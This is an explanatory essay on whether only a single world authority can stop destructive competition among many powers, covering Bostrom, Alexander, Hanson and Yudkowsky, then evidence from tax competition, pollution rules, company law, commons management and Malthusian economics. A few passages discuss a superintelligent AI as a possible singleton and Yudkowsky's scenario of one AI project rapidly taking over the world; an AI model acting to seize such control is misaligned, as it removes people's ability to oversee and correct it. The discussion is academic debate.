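# The case for competitive futures with many powers: replies to the race-to-the-bottom argument for a single world authority

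## The argument that only a single world authority can stop destructive competition

A singleton is a world order with one decision-making power at the top. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the word this sense. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) distinguishes a singleton by its ability to prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control the major features of its domain. A world government could be a singleton, and so could a sufficiently powerful AI or a binding alliance. The opposite is a multipolar world, like today's, in which several independent powers compete and none can overrule the rest.

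Some philosophers hold that a world of many competing powers with technologically advanced minds would destroy most of what people value, and that only a single world authority, or "singleton", could prevent this. The replies come mostly from economists, of whom Robin Hanson of George Mason University is the best known. The two sides disagree about which future to hope for, which is a separate question from whether a singleton will form, since a person can expect one and dread it. The EA Forum (2021), a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, uses the term "singleton hypothesis" for the prediction that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton.

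A race to the bottom is competition in which each party gives up something all of them value so as not to lose to the others. Selection pressure is the tendency of traits that help their bearers multiply or gain resources to become more common. It works on firms and customs as well as on animals, and nobody has to intend the result. Slack is the resources an agent can spend on what it values without losing its place to rivals. For example, a tenant farmer whose land yields well above the rent can keep a flower bed. If her neighbours bid up the rent until only the hardest-working household can pay it, she has to give up the flower bed to keep the farm.

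### Bostrom's two scenarios

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, set out the argument step by step. He wrote against what he calls the Panglossian view, that the long record of progress from simple cells to modern prosperity gives good grounds for expecting evolution to keep heading somewhere desirable. He replies that the record proves little, because even if life died out on 99.9% of planets before intelligent observers evolved, observers on the remaining planets would still look back on an unbroken run of success. His main point is that even if progress so far was close to inevitable, it could turn bad while minds and societies go on growing more complex, without any sudden catastrophe.

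His first scenario, the "mindless outsourcers", starts with emulations, which are software copies of particular human brains (Bostrom calls them uploads). Some people have themselves copied many times. Engineers then learn to isolate parts of an emulated mind and connect them to parts of other minds. Parts that follow a common standard work together better and bring in more money, so there is pressure to standardise. An emulation can now rent a module for arithmetic instead of knowing it, later hire one for language, and finally leave its personal decisions to an executive module that reads its goals and manages its assets. Emulations can still do these things for themselves, as some people knit their own cardigans, but those that do are less efficient and gradually lose out to those that outsource.

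This process could end in an economy of extraordinary intelligence in which nobody is conscious, so nobody would benefit from its wealth. Bostrom compares its inhabitants to corporations and states, which are complex but valued only for what they do for the people in them. He objects to the lack of consciousness rather than to machines, since he thinks a conscious mind on silicon matters as much as one made of neurons.

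Bostrom himself points to a weakness in this argument. Modules may need so much fitting to one another that bundles of roughly human size turn out to be the most efficient, in which case human-like minds would remain competitive. Economists have long studied a similar question, why firms do some work in-house and buy in the rest, and Bostrom notes that the large literature on it bears on his scenario, though he doesn't review it. He sees no compelling reason to be confident that human-like bundles would win. That uncertainty is reasonable, but it is not evidence that outsourcing would win.

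In the second scenario, "all work and no fun", minds stay conscious but lose everything that makes consciousness worth having. Our inclination to humour, love, sport, art and friendship evolved because it helped our ancestors. In future, the advantage may lie in constant, repetitive work for a tiny gain in output.

One could reply that seemingly useless behaviour is common in nature because it advertises quality, as the peacock's tail does, and that advanced minds would also have qualities to advertise. Bostrom gives reasons to doubt that this would preserve much of value. Emulations reproduce by copying themselves rather than mating, so sexual selection may no longer operate. An auditor who can inspect a mind directly could certify its qualities more efficiently than any display, just as lenders today check bank statements rather than wristwatches. Much display is also wasteful, as in the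 potlatch ceremonies he cites of the Kwakiutl in the American Northwest, at which chiefs competed by destroying wealth in public. These are reasons not to rely on display, though it might still preserve something of value.

### Copyable minds and the return of Malthus

People in rich countries have a lot of slack, even though strong selection would be expected to remove it. Bostrom attributes this to the world economy having long grown faster than the population. In his account, population growth has been limited because most people do not want as many children as they could have and because humans reproduce slowly. He calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium, a state that selection has not yet had time to correct.

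Emulation would remove both limits on population growth. Copying is nearly instantaneous and a copy needs no childhood, so Bostrom thinks the population could double in days or less. Reluctance to multiply would not last either, because the few who want many copies would soon make up most of the population. At one doubling a day, a single emulation becomes about a billion in thirty days. No economy grows that fast, and a state that guaranteed every copy a minimum income would go bankrupt. Settling space would not prevent this, because even expansion in all directions at the speed of light adds resources at a rate proportional to *t*², where *t* is time. Unrestrained population grows exponentially, which eventually outpaces any power of *t*.

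Income would then fall to the level that just sustains the population. This is the Malthusian condition, named after Thomas Malthus, who argued that higher wages lead workers to raise more surviving children, which increases the number of workers and pushes wages back down. Bostrom makes clear that this step depends on unrestricted copying. An enforced limit on copies would stop the fall, so the question becomes who could enforce it.

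### Two ways of being outcompeted

Bostrom calls agents who keep consciousness and its pleasures "eudaemonic". They could be outcompeted as species are in biology, dying out as rivals take over their resources. They could also survive indefinitely, even with no fall in numbers, while their share of the world's population and wealth shrinks towards zero.

A society can fall far behind a rival and still grow much richer. If two societies start at equal size, and one grows at 3% a year while the other grows at 2% because it spends more on leisure, the slower one will be about seven times richer after a century. Its rival will then be 2.65 times its size, and about 130 times its size after five centuries, without either having taken anything from the other.

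Bostrom also regards the shrinking share as a disaster, because the resources spent on joyless growth could have gone to something meaningful. This is the more contestable of his two verdicts. Later in the same paper, he allows that agents without consciousness might be beneficial on balance if they increased total resources, even if they reduced the eudaemonic share. The two positions are compatible only if we judge outcomes by the quantity of resources that eudaemonic agents control. By that measure, a shrinking share is a disaster if those agents would otherwise have controlled more, but it may be no loss if the economy would otherwise have been smaller.

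### Why a local power would lose

Suppose one of the bad scenarios is where things are heading. One remedy would be to prevent joyless competitors from arising. Bostrom rejects it. Error-checking can keep copies identical, but minds also learn, enhance themselves and combine in ways that nobody can fully predict, and a society static enough to rule this out would be undesirable in itself. Besides, some people alive today would happily give up leisure and multiply if they could. The other remedy is to change what pays. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that keep their own faculties, which would cost less than a ban because outsourcing would continue where it is most useful. (He has three reasons for doubting that an unaided market would do the same.)

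If a single country adopts this policy, the tax and the subsidy lower its output unless enjoyment happens to be the most productive way to live. A neighbour without them grows faster. The policy limits selection within the country but not between countries, so the protective country ends up marginal or extinct, or it repeals the policy. It may well do so early, since its leaders can see what is coming. Where populations double in days, all of this could happen quickly. A singleton avoids the problem because it has no external competitors that could outgrow it if it produces less than it might.

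The paper's core argument contains a step that needs more support. Slow growth alone does not abolish a country's policies. The society growing at 2% in the example can keep its leisure as long as it can hold its territory. The conclusion therefore depends on societies with larger economies eventually gaining the power to dispossess it. Bostrom finds it "questionable" that the eudaemonic agents could hold out in the long run, but he does not show that they couldn't. He also concedes that an open struggle for resources need not eliminate them. Alliances would shift, and if advanced minds could bind themselves permanently and verifiably to one side, some eudaemonic agents might bargain their way into the winning coalition. But he observes that this coalition would itself be a kind of singleton, reached by a wasteful and risky route.

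Bostrom's singleton need not be oppressive or even very visible. It could be a democratic world government, a superintelligent machine, a world dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a widely shared, self-enforcing moral code. This broad definition makes the conclusion easier to accept but less precise. If a self-enforcing code counts, someone who favours many competing powers under common, effective rules may already favour a singleton.

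Bostrom presents these scenarios as possibilities and sees no strong reason for or against assuming that they are the default. His thesis is that if they are the default, only a singleton could avert them. Even then, he adds, what to do at present is a separate question, because building a singleton could increase the risk of a global and permanent tyranny.

### Moloch

The popular version of the argument is "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. Moloch is the devouring god in Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", and Alexander uses the name for systems that everyone in them hates but nobody can leave. *"Moloch's bargain"?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, traces the name's use in a paper on AI agents by El and Zou back to Alexander's essay.

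Alexander's model case is an island of rats. The first arrivals have plenty and spend their time on art. After a few generations the island is full, a sect that gives up art for foraging leaves slightly more descendants, and eventually no rat makes art. He finds the same pattern in sweatshops, arms races, and families who take a second job to outbid each other for houses near good schools. In each case, competitors can gain an edge by sacrificing something they value. Those who do so prosper until everyone has made the same sacrifice, which leaves them all in the same relative positions as before but without the thing they gave up.

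Bostrom's argument relies on copyable minds, at least for the speed it predicts, but Alexander's does not. This makes Alexander's argument easier to test against history, but he also has to explain why competition has not already driven the world to the bottom. He names four restraints. Resources are sometimes abundant. Bodies have limits, so a starved slave works badly. Much competition rewards satisfying human wants, as when a coffee plantation has to please drinkers and attract pickers. People also coordinate, mainly through governments. He expects technology to weaken all four restraints. For instance, a plantation that replaces its pickers with robots no longer has to attract workers. His remedy is a "Gardener" over the entire universe, a superintelligence that shares human values.

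Nintil's reply, *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, attributes Alexander's pessimism largely to an assumption that agents are wholly selfish, and argues that setting selfishness at 95% instead of 100% already gives niceness a chance to win. That must depend on how strongly selection acts against the other 5%, and in Alexander's rat example it acts very strongly. Other readers disputed his remark that a monarch stands outside all competition, since real monarchs have to spend much of their effort keeping their generals and officials loyal. The same objection applies to singletons. Bostrom had anticipated it, because he requires a singleton to regulate its internal affairs so that no challenge to its constitution can arise, which is much harder than having no foreign rivals.

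### The exchange of 2008

In November 2008, Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and theorist on AI risk, on the blog Overcoming Bias. Bostrom had written about slow erosion, but they discussed whether one project could suddenly pull so far ahead that it could rule the world if it chose. In a comment on his own post, *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson (2008) had suggested that even highly automated producers might each specialise and keep supplying one another. In "Total Tech Wars" he then warned against talking as if the opposite were true. He argued that anyone can frame a new technology as a war, because every new technology produces winners and losers, and that a total war exists once a substantial group believes it does. Yet most conflict in modern societies happens within "systems of peace and property", where the winners seldom do the losers much harm.

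Yudkowsky answered that beliefs matter only under some patterns of technological progress. If progress is smooth, no party can take over everything, whether or not the parties share what they learn. If it is steeper, whether one party pulls ahead depends on whether they share, and the expectation of war can be self-fulfilling. If it comes in sudden large jumps, a single discovery may let the party that makes it take over, even if the parties had shared their earlier discoveries. He put AI in this last category.

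The next day, in "Singletons Rule OK", Yudkowsky explained why he found the future without a singleton "obviously abhorrent". He argued that many powers, each physically able to attack any other, would spend vast resources on defence and deterrence. Without a central system of property rights, they would also race to seize whatever was unclaimed. He added that a world that reliably prohibits slavery must have some way to stop agents from doing certain things with their own computers. He did not insist on a sudden takeover, and suggested that emulations might set up a constitutional order under majority control. Failing a singleton, he asked for "certain stable global properties".

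Hanson agreed that it was not obvious people would reject a singleton if they could choose its kind. He said he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition if he accepted the assumptions behind it, but he did not. He found it hardest to believe that an AI could improve so fast, doubling its abilities in an hour for example, that no rival team had time to react. He was also wary of the war it might take to create a singleton. A project that announced a plan to take over the world and then proved unable to do so could provoke serious conflict for nothing. Bostrom's comparison of finished worlds largely leaves out these risks of creating a singleton.

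### The five premises

Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. Competition uses up all slack. Whoever spends resources on anything except competing loses, sooner or later, to someone who does not.
2. Copyable minds return the world to subsistence, because their numbers can grow faster than any economy.
3. Such a world would be bad, whether its inhabitants are unconscious or merely joyless, or because little of value is left in lives of constant work.
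4. Rivals cannot avoid ruinous conflict. With no power above them, they fight or arm, and they waste what they race to seize.
5. A singleton could prevent all this and would do better than a multipolar world, even after allowing for its own dangers.

The first four premises describe a danger and only the fifth supports a remedy, so a critic can accept the danger in full and still reject the singleton. The main defenders of competition reject different premises. Nintil's reply denies premise 1. Hanson accepts premise 2, whose economics he worked out ten years before Bostrom's paper, but denies premise 3 and doubts premise 4. Simon Goldstein of the University of Hong Kong and Peter Salib of the University of Houston deny premise 5. Their paper *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that market economies under democratic government are the best approach to the far future. A conversation about the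 paper in Forethought's *Liberalism Forever* presents their "null hypothesis" that these existing institutions may already hold most of the answers.

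## Tax rates, pollution rules and company law: how far real races go down

According to premise 1, competition uses up all slack. Governments compete for factories, investors and company registrations, and economists and lawyers have spent decades measuring the results. A country that taxes profits to pay for schools, or makes a smelter filter its smoke, spends resources on something other than attracting investors. If premise 1 is right, neighbours that tax and regulate less should eventually force it to stop.

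### Why tax rates fall and where they stop

Suppose ten firms each make a profit of $100 million a year and would make the same profit in either of two countries. Both countries tax profits at 30%, five firms settle in each, and each government collects $150 million. If one government cuts its rate to 29%, all ten firms move there and it collects $290 million, while the other collects nothing. The other can win them all back by cutting its rate to 28%. Each government keeps gaining by undercutting the other until the rate is close to zero, and both then collect less than they did at 30%.

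Suppose each country also has firms that cannot move, such as mines and restaurants, with total profits of $500 million. A government can drop out of the race, keep its rate at 30% and collect $150 million from these firms alone. To attract the ten mobile firms as well, it has to charge every firm the lower rate. At 10%, it would collect the same $150 million from total profits of $1.5 billion. Below 10%, it would collect less than if it had dropped out, so the undercutting stops at that rate. This floor depends on every firm paying the same rate, because a government that can offer mobile firms a special deal has no reason to stop at 10%.

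Mobile firms may also have reasons to stay put. If a firm makes $100 million in one country and would make $80 million in another that charges no tax, the first country can tax it at up to 20% before the firm gains by leaving. Industrial clusters create such advantages because firms do better with suppliers, customers and skilled workers nearby. *Agglomeration, integration and tax harmonization* (Baldwin and Krugman, 2004) presents a model in which a region with a cluster can keep a higher tax rate than its neighbours without losing capital. In the model, the gap in tax rates first widens and then narrows as the economies become more integrated.

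Swiss municipalities are a good test of how firms respond to taxes because their tax burdens differ. *Do Agglomeration Economies Reduce the Sensitivity of Firm Location to Tax Differentials?* (Brülhart, Jametti and Schmidheiny, 2012) compared the number of new firms across them and found that firms in the most clustered fifth of sectors responded less than half as strongly to tax differences as firms in the least clustered fifth. LSE's *Firms in clustered industries are prepared to pay higher taxes* (2013) gives an illustration in which a tax cut of one percentage point attracts 0.051 additional software firms but only 0.023 additional watchmakers. Local governments seem to know this, since *Do governments tax agglomeration rents?* found that German municipalities with industry clusters choose higher business tax rates.

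### Corporate tax since 1985

In *The Missing Profits of Nations*, Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman (2022) report that the world's average statutory corporate tax rate (the rate set by law) fell from 49% in 1985 to 24% in 2018, and they name tax competition as one of the causes. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that also hosts international tax negotiations, covers a different group of countries in its *Corporate Tax Statistics 2026* (2026). The average for that group falls from 28.0% in 2000 to 21.5% in 2019, then levels off at 21.2% in both 2020 and 2026.

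Corporate tax revenue rose over the same period, from an average of 2.5% of GDP in 2000 to 3.5% in 2023 across 135 jurisdictions in the OECD's *Corporate tax revenues*. If the averages for rates and revenue are roughly comparable, taxed profits must have grown by about 85% relative to GDP, probably partly because profits now make up a larger share of national income. Tørsløv and colleagues estimate that this share rose by about four percentage points in the high-tax countries of the European Union between 1985 and 2015.

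The race therefore did not wipe out corporate tax revenue, though it may well have cost governments some. At the average tax rate for the year 2000, the profits taxed in 2023 would have yielded about 4.6% of GDP. That is an upper bound, since a higher rate would also have driven more profits abroad.

A multinational can move its profits abroad while leaving its factories and staff where they are. For example, a subsidiary in a low-tax country can own the group's patents and charge the rest of the group fees to use them. To measure this profit shifting, Tørsløv and colleagues compared foreign-owned and local firms in tax havens. Local firms typically made 30 to 40 cents of profit for each dollar of wages, but foreign-owned firms in Ireland made $8. Differences in capital such as machinery could explain no more than a tenth of the excess. Their preferred estimate is that in 2015 multinationals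 shifted 36% of the profits they made outside their home countries to havens.

The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, objected that an early version of the study confused ordinary tax competition among developed countries with evasion through rogue ones. That difference matters for deciding whom to blame, but it hardly affects the test here, because premise 1 is about ordinary competition. Keen and Konrad's *The theory of international tax competition and coordination* makes a more useful distinction, between moving productive capital and shifting paper profits. A factory may stay where it is because the location is good, while a patent can move to Bermuda without losing anything. Where moving costs almost nothing, competition is much closer to that among the ten firms in the example.

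### The global minimum tax

In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed to limit tax competition with a minimum tax on companies with annual revenue above €750 million. It aims to make these companies pay an effective rate of at least 15% wherever they operate. If a company pays only 5% on its profits in Bermuda, its home country can collect the remaining ten percentage points. If the home country doesn't, other countries where the company operates can.

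Under these rules a haven gains little from a low rate, because other governments collect what it leaves untaxed. It does better to raise its own rate to 15% with a "domestic top-up tax". The Tax Foundation found that by 2025 nine of the 18 countries with statutory rates below 15% had such a tax, as did six of the 15 with no corporate tax, including Bermuda, Guernsey and Jersey. Few companies seem to have left in response. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) quotes Guernsey's treasury lead, who put the share of multinationals relocating at under 10%. Saudi Arabia will introduce its own top-up tax in January 2027, according to *Saudi Arabia to impose 15% minimum top-up tax on multinational companies* (Khaleej Times, 2026).

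The global minimum tax rules took effect in 2024. Leigh Thomas of Reuters reported that more than 60 countries and territories had adopted them by July 2026. The OECD estimates that they raised between €79 billion and €109 billion in the first year, or 2.4% to 3.4% of the world's corporate tax receipts. The OECD paper *MNE responses to the global minimum tax* compares companies just above the €750 million threshold with companies just below it, before and after the change. It finds that the larger companies paid higher effective rates, with no significant drop in investment or employment. The Cato Institute's *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD’s Own Selling Points* objects that this finding is premature, which is fair, since companies plan large investments years ahead. The OECD (2026) separately forecasts that the tax will reduce profit shifting by between 22.6% and 44.6%, which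 would leave more than half of it in place.

The United States has since left part of the system. According to the accounting firm EY (2026), groups with an American parent no longer face top-up taxes from third countries from 2026, though they still pay a domestic top-up tax where one exists. A haven without a domestic top-up tax can therefore compete for their profits again. American companies had been the heaviest users of havens, shifting more than half of their foreign profits in 2015, compared with about a quarter for other multinationals. They still owe a 14% American tax on foreign profits, but the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, expects the minimum tax to be less effective than it would have been under the 2021 agreement.

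Competition may also move from tax rates to subsidies. A bill described in Legal 500's *Irish Finance Bill* (2026) writes the American exemption into Irish law and extends a credit that refunds 35% of what companies spend on research. Such credits resemble the special deals that removed the floor in the two-country example.

The minimum tax probably does not fully explain why statutory rates stopped falling, because the average had stopped falling by 2020, before the agreement. Governments may have anticipated the deal, which was already under negotiation, or the remaining profits may have been too firmly tied to their locations for further cuts to be worthwhile. Either way, independent states negotiated the minimum that now exists. Their agreement also shows the weakness of such bargains, since the most powerful participant obtained an exemption and nobody could overrule it.

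### Dirty industries and clean cars

The fear about pollution rules is that dirty industries will move to countries with weak rules, known as pollution havens, and that other governments will then weaken their own rules to keep those industries. Good evidence shows that some firms do move. Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor, in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (2008), studied American trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 manufacturing industries between 1977 and 1986. Net imports rose most in the industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most. But for the average industry, those costs explained only about a tenth of the growth in trade. Controlling pollution is a small part of the cost of most products, and a firm that moves to avoid that cost gives up the other advantages of its location.

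When a pollution rule is expensive to meet, it can shift production abroad and do serious harm there. In 2009 the United States tightened its limit on lead in the air, which mainly affected plants that recycle car batteries. Shinsuke Tanaka, Kensuke Teshima and Eric Verhoogen (2022) found that lead levels fell sharply near the American plants, while exports of used batteries to Mexico rose. Mexican recyclers increased production, and the health of newborns within two miles of their plants worsened compared with that of newborns slightly farther away.

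Evidence that governments weaken their rules in response is harder to find. José Luis Ricón, who writes the blog Nintil, cites studies that found no race to the bottom in emissions or environmental certification. He argues that if such races were common, the world would look like one giant Hong Kong, and that they are rare because politics is not a market.

Sometimes competition pushes standards up. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995). California had stricter exhaust limits than the rest of the United States, and its car market was too large for manufacturers to give up. Once they had paid to develop cleaner cars, they had some reason to support strict limits elsewhere, because rivals that sold only in laxer markets would then face the same costs. German carmakers that exported to America backed tighter European limits in the 1980s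 for this reason.

The effect works best for rules about products, because a government can keep a dirty car out of its market. It does much less to reduce factory pollution, since a recycled battery works equally well whether or not the plant poisoned its neighbours. A higher authority can also stop a race to the top, as well as a race to the bottom. California needed the federal government's permission to set its own emission limits, and in June 2025 Congress and President Trump withdrew permission for its latest car rules. California challenged the decision in court.

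### The market for company law

An American company can register in any state, wherever it does business, and that state's law then governs how its managers must treat its shareholders. About two-thirds of the 500 largest American companies have chosen Delaware, a small state that gets a large part of its revenue from registration taxes. William Cary, a law professor and former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in 1974 that competition for registrations was a race to the bottom. He reasoned that because managers choose where to register, a state that wants the fees will offer laws that favour managers over shareholders. Cary wanted Congress to set minimum standards.

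Ralph Winter of Yale replied in 1977 that Cary had left out the investors. If Delaware law allowed managers to enrich themselves, investors would pay less for shares in Delaware companies. Raising money would then cost those companies more, and their low share prices would tempt someone to buy them and replace the managers. Managers who want to keep their jobs should therefore choose laws that investors like, and states that compete for companies should improve their laws. The argument is weakest where it relies on takeovers, because many states, including Delaware, later passed laws that make hostile takeovers harder and so protect managers from being replaced.

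Share prices allow a rough test of Cary's prediction that Delaware law makes companies worth less. Robert Daines (2001) found that between 1981 and 1996 Delaware companies had higher market values, relative to the cost of replacing their assets, than similar companies elsewhere. Guhan Subramanian (2004) found this advantage only among small companies and only until 1996. Larger companies, which made up 98% of his sample by size, showed no difference in any year from 1991 to 2002. Neither result supports Cary's prediction, but comparisons between states would miss any harm that the race had done to all states alike.

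Recent events look more like Cary's account. In January 2024, a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla, and the company moved its registration to Texas later that year. In March 2025, Delaware made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals between a company and its controlling owner. Even so, federal securities law limits how far any state can weaken shareholder protections.

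### Fishers and farmers who limited themselves

Nintil also discusses Alexander's story of 1,000 fish farms that share a lake. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from each one costs every farm $1 a month, so no farm earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month. If everyone installs one, each farm earns $700. A farmer who then switches his filter off earns $999 while the others earn $699, so they switch theirs off too and profits return to zero.

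The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected real cases of this kind in *Governing the Commons* (1990). At Alanya in Turkey, about a hundred fishers had come to blows over the best places to fish. After years of trial and error, they made a list of fishing spots, far enough apart that one boat's nets did not block another's. Each September they drew lots for a starting spot. From September to January each boat moved one spot east every day, and from January to May one spot west, so everyone had a turn at the best places. The system needed no inspectors, because anyone who took a good spot out of turn would meet the fisher whose turn it was.

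Farmers around Valencia in Spain have shared irrigation canals in a similar way for centuries, under rules that one group wrote down in 1435. In many places the farmer next in line for water waits at the gate and watches the farmer ahead. The farmers elect officials to run the canals, and those officials sit as a court outside the cathedral every Thursday to settle disputes.

Ostrom also studied failures, such as the Turkish fisheries at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir, where fishers never agreed on limits. Comparing the cases, she identified eight conditions that lasting systems tend to meet. It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends. The rules suit local conditions, and the people who live under them can change them. Users, or monitors who answer to them, watch what others take. Penalties start small and grow with repeated offences, and there is a cheap way to settle disputes.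 The state lets users organise. Larger systems are built in layers from smaller ones. Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 later studies in 2010 and found these conditions well supported.

These communities show that people can protect shared slack without a ruler forcing them to. But they were small, with between 50 and 15,000 people in the cases Ostrom concentrated on, and they could usually keep newcomers out. A fishery that couldn't limit who used it would fail her first condition.

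### Imperfect competition and how long it can last

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz generalizes from observations like these in *Moloch Hasn't Won*. He grants Alexander that perfect competition would destroy everything of value except what competitors compete on. In *Perfect Competition*, the next part of the series, he points out that the world still contains plenty of value, and concludes that competition is imperfect. Going through Alexander's examples, he notes that local governments pass rules businesses dislike, most military budgets stay at a reasonable share of the economy, and most families do not spend everything they have on housing. He thinks people who believe that any sacrifice for a competitive edge is unavoidable are treating a limiting case as if it described the actual world.

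Ricón adds that economic competition differs from natural selection because people can see where it leads. Rivals sign contracts, form cartels or merge, as two struggling online payment companies did in 2000 to form PayPal. Alexander later moved some way towards his critics, arguing in *Studies On Slack* (Slate Star Codex, 2020) that evolution produces the best results somewhere between total competition and none.

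The evidence from taxes, pollution and company law supports Mowshowitz and Ricón about the present, but it does not show that competition will stay imperfect. Economists call competition perfect when there are many sellers of an identical product, anyone can enter the market, everyone is fully informed, and moving costs nothing. Copyable minds would bring labour markets much closer to that description. Copies of one worker are identical, they can enter a market as fast as someone can pay for hardware, and they can move between countries as easily as a patent. The tax record gives some idea of how much mobility matters, because tax competition affected factories far less than paper profits. Mowshowitz concedes that his optimism "won't cut it" against an artificial general intelligence.

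A defender of the singleton can also point out that coordination stopped some of these races, and that governments often supplied it. Ostrom's villages had courts and fines, Delaware operates under federal law, and havens began to tax multinationals because other states threatened to do so. These examples support common rules, but not the single authority that premise 5 requires. The minimum tax and the Alanya fishery worked without one, though both depended on the participants knowing who the others were and having time to respond. Premise 1 is therefore false as a general law of competition. It may still hold for competitors who can multiply faster than anyone can negotiate, so it depends on premise 2.

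## The Industrial Revolution: growth that outran population

Premise 2 is that copyable minds would return the world to subsistence. It applies an old theory about human populations to a new kind of mind, and that theory has one large exception. Over the past two centuries, the world's income per head has risen about tenfold, even though there are far more people. How this affects premise 2 depends on what caused it and whether the same causes would restrain minds that can copy themselves.

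### The Malthusian model

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, start from a simple equation for a farming economy:

*Y* = *A* · *Z*ᵅ · *L*¹⁻ᵅ

Here *Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology, *Z* is land and *L* is the number of workers. The exponent α, known as land's share, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how heavily output depends on land. Since the amount of land is fixed, extra workers have to crowd onto the same fields. If land's share is 0.5, twice as many workers produce only 1.41 times as much, and each of them ends up with 29% less. In terms of growth rates, the equation becomes:

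growth of income per head = growth of technology − (land's share × population growth)

The economic historian Brad DeLong estimates in *A Brief Note on the Near-Absence of Pre-1500 "Economic Growth"* that before 1500 technology improved by about 5% a century and population grew by about 10%, or roughly 0.05% and 0.1% a year. With a land share of 0.5, population growth lowers income growth by 0.05 percentage points a year, which cancels the gain from technology and keeps income per head flat. If technology grows at 1.5% a year and population at 1%, income per head rises by 1% a year and doubles in about seventy years.

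The model needs a second assumption, beyond the equation, to explain why population should grow just fast enough to cancel the gains from technology. It assumes that population grows when income is above subsistence and shrinks when it is below. In a simulation for *Yes: Pre-Modern Economies Were Meaningfully "Malthusian"* (2023), DeLong assumes that population grows by 1% a year when income is 40% above subsistence, and twice as fast when the gap is twice as large. If technology grows at 0.05% a year, income settles only 4% above subsistence, because population then grows by 0.1% a year, which cancels the gain from technology.

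On the same assumptions, technology growing at 1.5% a year would lift income to 2.2 times subsistence. Population would then be growing by 3% a year, and income would stop rising. Faster technological growth therefore makes people richer in this model, but income can keep rising only if population growth stops rising with it.

### Testing the model on the world before 1800

If the model is right, better technology before industrialisation should have raised population rather than income per person. Ashraf and Galor (2011) tested this across countries in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*. They used the number of years since a country's inhabitants took up farming as a stand-in for medieval technology, because early farmers had a head start in writing, metalwork and transport. Among the 31 countries with income estimates for the year 1500, 1% more years of farming went with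 1.34% more people per square kilometre but only 0.16% more income per person, an effect too small to distinguish from zero.

A sample of 31 countries cannot show that the effect was exactly zero, and the margin of error allows for one of about 0.4%. Medieval income figures are also rough. Ashraf and Galor considered whether Angus Maddison, who compiled the figures, had filled gaps by assuming that Malthus was right. Maddison denied it, and when Ashraf and Galor reweighted the data to allow for this, the effect on income was still far smaller than the effect on population.

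Repeated plagues halved England's population between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose substantially. As the population recovered, wages fell again. Bouscasse and colleagues found that by 1630 both population and wages were back almost exactly where they had been in 1300, as one would expect if technology had stood still and only the number of workers had changed.

Some writers, such as Rafael Guthmann, think this picture is too static. His *The Malthusian Trap Never Existed* argues that growth before the eighteenth century was real but slow, with long periods of decline in between. He points to the Bronze Age Near East and to Greece and Rome, where cities grew for centuries before they shrank. DeLong replied with his simulation, which includes only slow technological progress, the population response and random shocks such as plagues and good harvests. In one run, living standards still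 rise for 500 years and then collapse. This is a fair defence of the model, but it makes the model hard to refute, since five-century booms and flat incomes are both compatible with it.

The historian Bret Devereaux accepts Malthus's logic but doubts that it explains much of history. In *On the Use and Abuse of Malthus* (2025), he argues that farming populations grew so slowly that an invention, an invasion or a plague usually arrived before they reached the limit. A better plough or a wider trading network could therefore leave people with what he calls "headroom" for centuries.

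Devereaux also objects to measuring welfare by food alone. A Roman who ate 3,000 calories a day under a tiled roof, with good pottery and clean water from an aqueduct, lived better than someone who ate the same amount in a mud hut. This counts against the strictest version of the theory, which the economic historian Gregory Clark defends in *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy*. Clark argues that the average person in 1800 was, if anything, materially worse off than our remote ancestors. DeLong takes the milder view that even in a Malthusian society, a taste for luxuries or a custom of marrying late can keep average income well above bare survival.

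### How England escaped

Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that English productivity did not grow between 1250 and 1600. It then grew by about 2% a decade until 1800, and by 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. Both rates are well below DeLong's estimate of technological progress since 1875, which is about 2% a year.

Land also became less important. Steam engines ran on coal, so producing energy took less land. If population grows by 1% a year, a fall in land's share from 0.5 to 0.1 adds 0.4 percentage points a year to the growth of income per head, even without better technology. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the faster growth of output during the Industrial Revolution to this change.

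It also helped that people multiply slowly. In England a doubling of income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade, and after a plague the population took more than a century to recover half of its losses. Population growth was still fast enough to hold back wages in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, a period economic historians call "Engels' Pause". For several decades much of the gain from industrialisation went into supporting more people, as Malthus would have expected, and wages could rise permanently only once births fell.

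### Why families became smaller

Fertility began to fall steeply in most of Western Europe in the 1870s. Galor (2011) points out in *The Demographic Transition* that the decline began in the same decade in countries with very different incomes, which is evidence against the common explanation that people had become rich enough to prefer other things to children. In 1870, income per head was about 60% of the English level in Germany and about a third in Finland. The timing in England also counts against the explanation that parents needed fewer births once more children survived, because death rates there had been falling since the 1730s and fertility rose for decades afterwards.

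Galor thinks parents had fewer children mainly because demand for education grew. As technology changed faster, schooling paid better, so parents invested more in each child. In his model, parents devote a fixed share of their time to children, and the number they have is that share divided by the time each child takes. Suppose the share is 40%. If a child without schooling takes 10% of the parents' time, they have four. If schooling each child takes another 10%, they have two. A higher wage doesn't change the number in this model, because parents can afford more children but also give up more pay for each hour they spend with them.

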